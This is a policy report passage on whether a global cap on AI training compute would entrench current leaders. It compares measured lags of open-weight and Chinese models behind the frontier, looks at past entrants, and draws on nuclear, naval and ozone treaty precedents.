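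Open-weight models make it harder for leaders to profit from their position. Ball complained, when attacking K3, that such models reduce the returns on frontier ones. Under a cap, a leader could not respond by training a much larger model, so it would have to compete on price and service with anyone who could run the best open-weight model.

Governments may also encourage customers to stay with their current suppliers. Anthropic urges Washington to promote American AI abroad, and argues that "locking in" American infrastructure now would deny China's AI industry the footholds it needs to compete later. If that policy succeeded before a cap began, a late entrant might match the leaders' models only after the hospitals, banks and ministries it hoped to serve had signed long contracts with the leaders.

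## How fast followers have caught up so far

Followers have lately matched most new models within months, which limits the time a leader has to tie customers to a better product. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on public sale. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October. Both open-weight models came from Chinese companies that are short of chips. This record is the closest available evidence because no follower has had to catch up under a cap, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured.

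### Four months or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

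This measure does not reflect how far the leader has since advanced. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same scale, but Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days if Claude had scored 500.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. But the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. It is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

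Estimates of how far followers trail differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps. The top score was 169 in October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a single release brought about four months of average progress. That put followers much further behind in points but no further behind in days.

A follower's score also usually falls between two of the leaders' models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag in that case. Counting from the next model above understates it, and counting from the next model below overstates it. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to the leaders' and followers' scores and compare the lines. In the cybersecurity estimate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March)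 and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), so Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its lag in October as six to seven months.

### The choice of tests

The choice of tests causes bigger disagreements about the size of the gap. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts the same model 2.2 months behind, using another index from Artificial Analysis.

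CAISI fixed its list of nine tests before seeing results. The tasks in two of the tests are private, so developers cannot train on them. On GPQA, a public science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

To combine the tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

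p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving five subject areas equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

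*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2, from June 2026, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Some developers probably train for well-known tests, and if followers do this more than leaders, the gap looks smaller than it is.

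Rankings can also change when the tests do. Artificial Analysis revised its main index in late October 2026, adding realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world under the old version to twelfth under the new one, with 47 points to the leader's 65. 祁 thinks the gap already existed but the old tests didn't show it.

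Gaps reported as percentages are the hardest to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Yet Kimi's 47 points are 28 percent below the leader's 65. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

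*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that in cybersecurity, recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

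| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
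| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Most of these figures describe the same few Chinese companies, because they make most of the best open-weight models. In 2026 they were probably three to eight months behind the American leaders, and closer to eight on tests that nobody could prepare for.

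### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these lags are measured between release dates, because developers rarely say when they finished training a model. The choice of date can matter as much as the choice of tests. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores almost the same as o3 on Epoch AI's index, came out in December 2025. That was seven and a half months after o3's release but more than eleven months after its announcement, though OpenAI may have improved o3 in between.

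According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, and GLM-5.3 arrived with a similar ability to build cyberattacks about five months after Anthropic announced its model. Raschka's method would leave out a model like Mythos Preview because it counts only models that the public can use.

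The lag between released models probably understates the leaders' advantage. Leaders and followers may both hold models back, but a company that competes by publishing its weights has a reason to release its best work quickly. Unreleased models would matter a great deal under a cap, since a leader could keep any it had trained before the cap began.

### Four entrants

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for models from five developers. The American compute figures are the least certain, and most of the scores could be off by several points.

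| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
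| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | unknown | 155.1 |

DeepSeek closed most of its gap through better methods. When V3 came out in December 2024, it matched a model nearly ten months old, the widest gap yaroslavvb records. R1 followed in January and was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The two figures come from different indexes, but the main change in that month was that DeepSeek had trained its model to reason. It had learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning was worth pursuing, and it worked out much of the method itself. It also drew on published papers and, if its American accusers are right, on distillation. Distillation may have helped slightly.

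DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within a point of it, using less than a hundredth of the compute. Improvements in methods over five months cannot explain a difference that large. xAI may have used its compute badly, DeepSeek may have gained from training on text written by stronger models, and Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute may be too high.

Moonshot has kept pace with the frontier and possibly gained on it. Its score rose from 145.6 in November 2025 to 151.6 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year against the frontier's 14. By Raschka's measure, its lag at release then fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. The dispute over K3 is about how much of this progress came from copying, and K3's cybersecurity results offer some evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3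 significantly below the newest frontier models in this area, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate attacks, because Moonshot would then have no such answers to copy. Still, K3 beat every earlier open-weight model at these tasks, so Moonshot must have done a good deal of the work itself.

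xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, caught up by spending. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored slightly above o3, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. So a new company went from nothing to roughly level in about two years. A month later GPT-5 scored higher with far less compute. If xAI had been limited to a run of GPT-5's size, the relation that Mertens and colleagues found suggests its model's odds of answering an exam question correctly would have been about half as good. The lead from spending did not last either. 祁 writes that the top ten of the Artificial Analysis ranking now belong almost entirely to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

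Meta is harder to classify. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Meta has had chips and money throughout and has hired expensive researchers, but it has not said how much compute Muse Spark took, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from spending and how much from method. Amazon designs its own chips and can afford almost any training run, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind at release, further behind than Moonshot's last two flagships.

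### The middle powers

The evidence for middle powers is much thinner. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, training data and code. The consortium wanted the Swiss to own a model they could inspect and change without asking anyone's permission. In the terms used at the start of this report, it sought a model good enough to use and made little attempt at parity of quality. The lags above compare American and Chinese developers almost exclusively and include no models from middle powers.

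Such projects have also been small. The larger *Thomson* model, another sovereign effort, took about a ninth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2. Every proposed ceiling, including MIRI's, would allow that much, so a cap would not have held the project back. It also would not have helped much, because money for the final run was not the project's main limit.

Mistral, a private French company, started when researchers left Meta's AI laboratory in 2023, a departure that SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus". Its founding shows that a middle power can attract people who have already built large models, but a company that depends on a few such people can lose them in the same way.

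### What carries over to a capped world

xAI's route would be closed, or nearly so. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would still have allowed Grok 4, but every leader could have trained at the same size, so xAI could not have made up for weaker methods by using several times more compute. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ or lower the run would have been illegal. Amazon's experience suggests that rich entrants without strong methods would then do worse than they do now.

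The Chinese companies are better evidence, because they already work under something like a ceiling. From May 2025 to January 2026, the training compute of the four Chinese models in the table stayed between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the best score rose by 6 points. That is about 9 points a year, roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, released twelve weeks apart with the same estimated compute, differ by 3 points. The error bars are wide, so the rate is only a rough guide, and the compute estimates may leave out some post-training, but progress clearly continued at roughly constant training compute.

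These companies also had a lot of help that a cap might take away. Leaders with far larger runs kept showing them what was possible and selling models whose output they could study, and some of the leaders' methods reached them through papers and rumours. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new kinds of task possible. Under a cap there would be fewer such advances to follow, which would let followers close the gap, as in Gan's model, but also slow their own progress. 祁 thinks American companies are already trying to limit what others can learn from them. If they succeeded just before a cap took effect, the Chinese record would overstate how fast a follower could learn.

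A lag of the same length would also matter less under a cap. Effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, so a follower four months behind trails by a factor of about 2.5, and one eight months behind by a factor of 6. If a cap stopped the growth in compute and methods kept improving threefold a year, the same lags would be factors of 1.4 and 2.1, assuming followers copied methods as quickly as they do now.

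China's record seems the most encouraging among fast followers. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Even so, Chinese companies have trailed the frontier by only seven months on average since 2023, though the gap has been as wide as 14 months.

### How long a pause would hold

Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next actor would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused. These estimates depend on how far behind the followers are, and they are not forecasts for a global cap, which would bind the followers too.

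Six months is well inside the range of measured lags, but it is probably too short for a full catch-up. A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer. At the start of 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points behind. A follower would need seven months to close that gap at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, or about eleven at the 9 points a year that Chinese companies managed on a nearly fixed training budget. It would also have less to copy as it got closer, and it would have to match the leaders' unreleased models. This fits the view of Lifland and colleagues that China would need about a year. China could, however, increase its training compute during an American pause, as far as its chip supply allowed.

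The estimate of a couple of years is much harder to test, since nobody has measured a lag for a third country. China's largest gap since 2023 was 14 months, and every middle power is further behind than China was then, so two years looks reasonable for a state starting with its own methods. xAI took about two years, but it had American chips and a labour market with many experienced researchers, which few middle powers could match.

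A new entrant could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be three months behind the public frontier on its first day, by Raschka's measure. Researchers from the paused American and Chinese laboratories might also join it. Countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18 percent of AI compute since 2022, more than China, but it is spread among many of them and American companies probably run much of it. A Gulf state or a group of European states that bought chips and hired well could plausibly catch up in less than two years, while a state that had to train its own engineers first would need much longer.

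## Late entrants under earlier arms and environmental treaties

Nobody has had to catch up under a compute cap, but states have had to catch up under treaties that limited nuclear tests, nuclear weapons, warships and ozone-depleting chemicals while some countries were ahead. India refused the nuclear treaties, Japan signed the naval one and later left it, and under the ozone treaty most latecomers got roughly what they had asked for.

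### A cap on the size of nuclear tests

A test explosion shows designers whether a bomb works and gives them measurements they can't easily get otherwise. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), the most powerful American test had reached 15,000 kilotons and the most powerful Soviet test about 50,000. The treaty is the closest precedent for a compute cap because it limited the size of each test but set no fixed limit on the number of tests.

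In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalls that the delegations left the figure blank in the text for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to choose at their summit. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty only entered into force in December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House text from 1976, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had both conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. With the results of its tests, the United States could still bring a new 1,200-kiloton bomb, the B83, into service in 1983. AI leaders that had trained above a compute ceiling would likewise keep what they had learned from their largest runs.

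### The complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The leaders had far more test data by then than anyone else.

| State | Tests before the treaty opened | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,030 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 715 | 0 |
| France | 210 | 0 |
| Britain | 45 | 0 |
| China | 45 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 2 |
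| Pakistan | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 |

American laboratories replaced nuclear test explosions with supercomputer simulations. They check these against old test data and "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows both the simulations and the experiments.

Some nuclear powers hurried to finish their tests before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) dates the moratorium of the United States, Russia, France and Britain to 1992, but France broke it in 1995 and kept testing into early 1996, partly to collect data for simulation. China tested during the negotiations and stopped in 1996. AI leaders that expected a compute cap would have the same reason to finish their largest training runs before it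 took effect.

### Why India refused

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, explained the refusal on 20 June 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). She objected that the draft banned only explosions, so the nuclear states could keep refining their weapons in laboratories. India also wanted a binding commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within a fixed period, but the draft mentioned disarmament only weakly, in its preamble. She concluded that the nuclear states wanted to keep their monopoly and saw the treaty merely as a way to stop others from getting the weapons. She added that India's neighbours had weapons programmes, and that India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others refused to disarm.

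Under a later clause, the treaty would enter into force only once 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. In *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), Gujral, India's foreign minister, complained to Parliament that the clause appeared after India had announced its refusal and withdrawn its stations from the monitoring network. He blamed the nuclear states' desire to keep their "nuclear hegemony".

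The Conference works by consensus, so India could block the text there, but the text's supporters took an identical one to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September. The United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996) records India's view that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had raised the same objections. Most of those countries still signed the treaty.

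According to RFE/RL (1996), the American ambassador called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban just to keep its nuclear option. India's own later account partly supports this. *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, which the government gave Parliament after its 1998 tests, says that India refused to sign primarily to safeguard its nuclear option, and that signing would have limited its nuclear potential "at an unacceptably low level". It adds that the lack of progress on disarmament deepened these reservations. The complaint about disarmament may still have been sincere, since India had called for a halt to testing in 1954, when fewer than 65 tests had taken place.

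In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices in three days. According to the Indian Embassy's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998), the last two were meant to supply data for better computer simulation and to make subcritical experiments possible. India had criticised the test-ban treaty for allowing both. The government then declared a moratorium on testing and said it now met the treaty's basic obligation. India may have stopped testing too early. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist on the tests, said the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield, though India's atomic energy officials denied this.

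India's objection to the laboratory loophole would also apply to a cap on training runs that left research unrestricted. MIRI's draft closes that loophole by restricting research, but India also wanted the leaders to disarm. For AI, that would mean leaders giving up their grandfathered models, which the draft does not require. A follower a few large training runs short of a capability it thought essential might do as India did and refuse the cap until it had completed those runs.

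The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has worked fairly well, even though it has never entered into force. CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect have not done so, including the United States, China, Russia and India. There have been ten tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before.

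A test ban is less like a compute cap in its effect on knowledge. It limits what a newcomer can learn more than what the leaders may possess, because the newcomer may not carry out even one test and the leaders keep their data secret. Under a compute cap, a newcomer could do as many runs below the ceiling as it could pay for, and could learn from published methods and open-weight models.

Ending a compute cap would also affect followers differently from ending the nuclear test ban. In 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), Lewis and Stein point out that it was unclear whether this meant explosions. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) agreed that other countries would respond with full tests, which would help them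 catch up on nuclear knowledge. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports a similar UN warning about reciprocal tests. If the experts are right, ending the ban would help the followers, because the leaders already have most of the data they need, whereas ending a compute cap would probably help the leaders, who could use their larger stock of chips at once.

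A test ban may also be easier to verify than a compute cap, though neither is simple. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to improve detection of nuclear tests in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock waves. China is alleged to be conducting such tests in secret.

### Two classes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

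The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

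The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for recognized nuclear-weapon states works like an exemption for AI models trained before a cap. India exploded its first device in 1974, too late to qualify, and like Pakistan and Israel it has never joined the treaty. The Indian government says it asked the major nuclear powers for security guarantees in the 1960s and decided not to sign when they refused.

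The Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament promise has a poor reputation among states outside the five recognised nuclear powers. Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* quotes Pranab Mukherjee, then India's foreign minister, telling the UN in 1995 that the intended balance of responsibilities "was never honoured". Criticism also came from within the nuclear states. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 6* (1996), John Edmonds, a former head of arms control at the British Foreign Office, accused Britain of double standards and argued that the treaty did not legitimise its weapons forever. That year, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations.

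The nuclear states can point to a fall in the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. All five are modernising their arsenals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text. The nuclear states have partly kept their promise if it was to make progress towards disarmament, but not if it was to give up their weapons.

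The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology has worked better for some members than for others. South Korea began by importing American reactors and later sold four of its own design to the United Arab Emirates. It caught up in civilian nuclear power, although its agreements with the United States still restrict uranium enrichment. Iran has been in a long dispute over enrichment because other states suspect that its civilian programme serves military ends.

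Tahir (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, gives a bleaker view from Pakistan, arguing that the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s let Washington decide who could have the knowledge, and that Washington is now making a similar offer with AI. Expertise, Tahir writes, "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Pakistan is a poor test of the NPT's promise, because it never joined and the United States sanctioned it over a weapons programme. Tahir's stronger example is from 2026, when the American government briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier models that universities and companies abroad already used. A follower that accepted a compute cap in exchange for access to a leader's models could lose that access in the same way.

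The NPT has also done much of what its sponsors wanted. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty. Most states without nuclear weapons accepted a permanently lower status, perhaps because they were safer if their neighbours accepted it too.

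Some proposals for AI copy this structure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield suggests allowing only states whose AI rules meet international standards to import advanced chips. Belfield notes that each category of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips may therefore be easier to control than nuclear supplies.

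Trained models are much harder to control than uranium because they are easy to copy. The gap between states with the technology and states without it would therefore close much faster in AI than it has for nuclear weapons, at least for states with enough chips to run the models.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of these ships for each country. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists the limits as 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio between the largest three was 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

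Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew that Japan would settle for 60. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States agreed to scrap or convert 13 capital ships under construction, and Japan agreed to do the same with six. The bargain was sensible for Japan because the American economy was several times larger, so Japan would probably have done worse in an unlimited race.

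Japan also got a promise, separate from the ratio, that the United States and Britain would not build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made it harder for the larger American and British fleets to fight near Japan.

Unfinished ships caused some of the hardest bargaining over the 1922 naval treaty. According to Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States completed two that were over 90 percent finished, and Britain, a leading naval power with none under construction, could build two new ones. Negotiators of a compute cap would face a similar dispute over half-finished training runs.

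Competition soon moved to ships the treaty hardly limited. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. All the major navies began to build cruisers up to the limit, and Japan built some that exceeded it. The treaty's limits on aircraft carriers also didn't apply to ships of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to displace about 8,000. By 1930 Japan had twelve heavy cruisers built or under construction, while the United States had just completed its first two.

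The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to these ships. It also barred new battleships until the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

| Type of ship | Limit set in | American tons | Japanese tons | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
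| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan got better ratios for smaller types of ship, but many of its officers saw the heavy cruiser ratio as a second humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few months after the government signed. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal overall limit, and the other powers refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice that December, and the Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

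Japan then started the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. As Katō had feared, the Americans responded with a building programme that Japan could not match. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act.

A compute cap would resemble the cruiser rules more than the battleship rules, because it would limit the size of each run but not the number of runs. Japan gained from the cruiser rules for a while because it built more cruisers than the United States did. A late entrant in AI could not expect the same advantage, since the leaders already have far more chips and are using them.

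Falling chip prices are the main reason to expect a different outcome from Japan's. The treaty fixed Japan's share by law, and it was still 60 percent in 1936. No proposed compute ceiling sets a lower limit for latecomers than for leaders, and cheaper chips should eventually let followers afford the largest training run allowed. Resentment of legal inferiority might be weaker under a compute cap, although followers could still resent a low ceiling with grandfathered models.

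### Delay and money under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. The protocol based each rich country's limit on its past use, so the largest users kept the largest allowances while they cut back. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the same cuts by ten years.

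China and India thought a delay was not enough, because their industries would still have to pay for new equipment and for chemicals that Western companies had patented. They stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production and consumption by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by around 2066. The protocol's Multilateral Fund has spent roughly $4 billion.

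China used the grace period to increase its CFC production and was the world's largest producer by the late 1990s. It later became the largest producer of replacement chemicals too. Technology transfer went less smoothly. Indian manufacturers complained that the few Western companies with the best replacement technology charged too much for it or wanted control of the business. Enforcement also failed for a time. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air measurements revealed the breach, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted, but no equivalent measurement would reveal an illegal training run.

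A fund for late entrants to AI would cost far more under a high compute cap than under a low one. At October 2026 rental prices, $4 billion would pay for about 2,700 training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP but fewer than three at 10²⁷. Under the lowest cap, the money would do more good if spent on staff, experiments and the chips to run models.

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries would be harder to copy in a compute cap. Those countries wanted refrigerators, and other chemicals could cool them just as well, so nobody needed CFCs permanently. Late entrants in AI want the capability that the cap restricts, and there may be no safe substitute for a larger training run. Ozone damage also built up gradually, so a few more years of modest CFC use in poor countries did limited harm. But if one model above the ceiling could be catastrophic, a ten-year exemption for latecomers would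 defeat the purpose of the cap.

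## The objection that a cap freezes today's leaders in place

India refused the nuclear treaties partly because it thought the states with weapons wanted to keep them and stop everyone else. Critics now say much the same about slowing AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said that once staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". As an argument against a compute cap, the complaint has four premises:

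1. Today's leaders reached the frontier while nobody limited the size of their training runs.
2. A ceiling that is the same for everyone stops latecomers from taking that route.
3. The leaders' other advantages outlast the start of the cap.
4. Nobody should gain a lasting privilege just from having acted first.

If all four are true, a cap is unfair to latecomers even though it sets the same limit for everyone.

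### How far the facts support it

The United States fits this history best. Its companies trained ever larger models with no legal limit, and the executive order of 2023 only required them to register the largest. Chinese companies came within months of the frontier despite American limits on the chips they could buy, so China can fairly complain that its rival had an easier path. But Brazil or Nigeria could make a similar complaint about China, which would start under a cap with most of the best open-weight models and enough chips to reach any proposed ceiling.

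A cap does stop latecomers from catching up by spending, as xAI did. This mainly hurts latecomers with a great deal of money, such as a Gulf state, and it hurts them more the lower the cap is. A country that could never have paid for a billion-dollar run loses no option it could have used soon.

Leaders would keep most of their other advantages under a cap, but the cap would create only some of them. Leaders already have more chips, staff and customers, and a limit on training would not change that. Exempting their existing models under a low ceiling would give them a new advantage. Without a cap, a follower might eventually train a model as large as the leader's best one, but a low ceiling would make that illegal. A research ban would likewise make it illegal for followers to develop methods that match the leaders'. The objection is therefore strongest against the MIRI draft, which combines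 a low ceiling, exemptions for existing models and a research ban, and weakest against a ceiling near the frontier that leaves research alone.

### Firms and regulatory capture

When the latecomer is a firm, the usual charge is regulatory capture, where established companies bend regulation to their own benefit. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) collects several versions of this charge against Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, after he called for slower AI progress. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's case would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that if people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and the barriers to entry.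 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings at the time.

Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought such accusations before. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only have meant that no company should lose ground by being careful, but a latecomer would object to an agreement that preserves every company's position.

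Amodei did not propose a compute cap, and he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. The most detailed plan for a cap comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that sells no models, and its ceiling would cut the leaders' new runs to a tiny fraction of their present size. A leading company would be unlikely to choose that for its own benefit unless it valued the exemption for its old models very highly. A self-interested company can still be right about a danger, so rules that burden newcomers more than leaders would be better evidence of regulatory capture than a company's motives.

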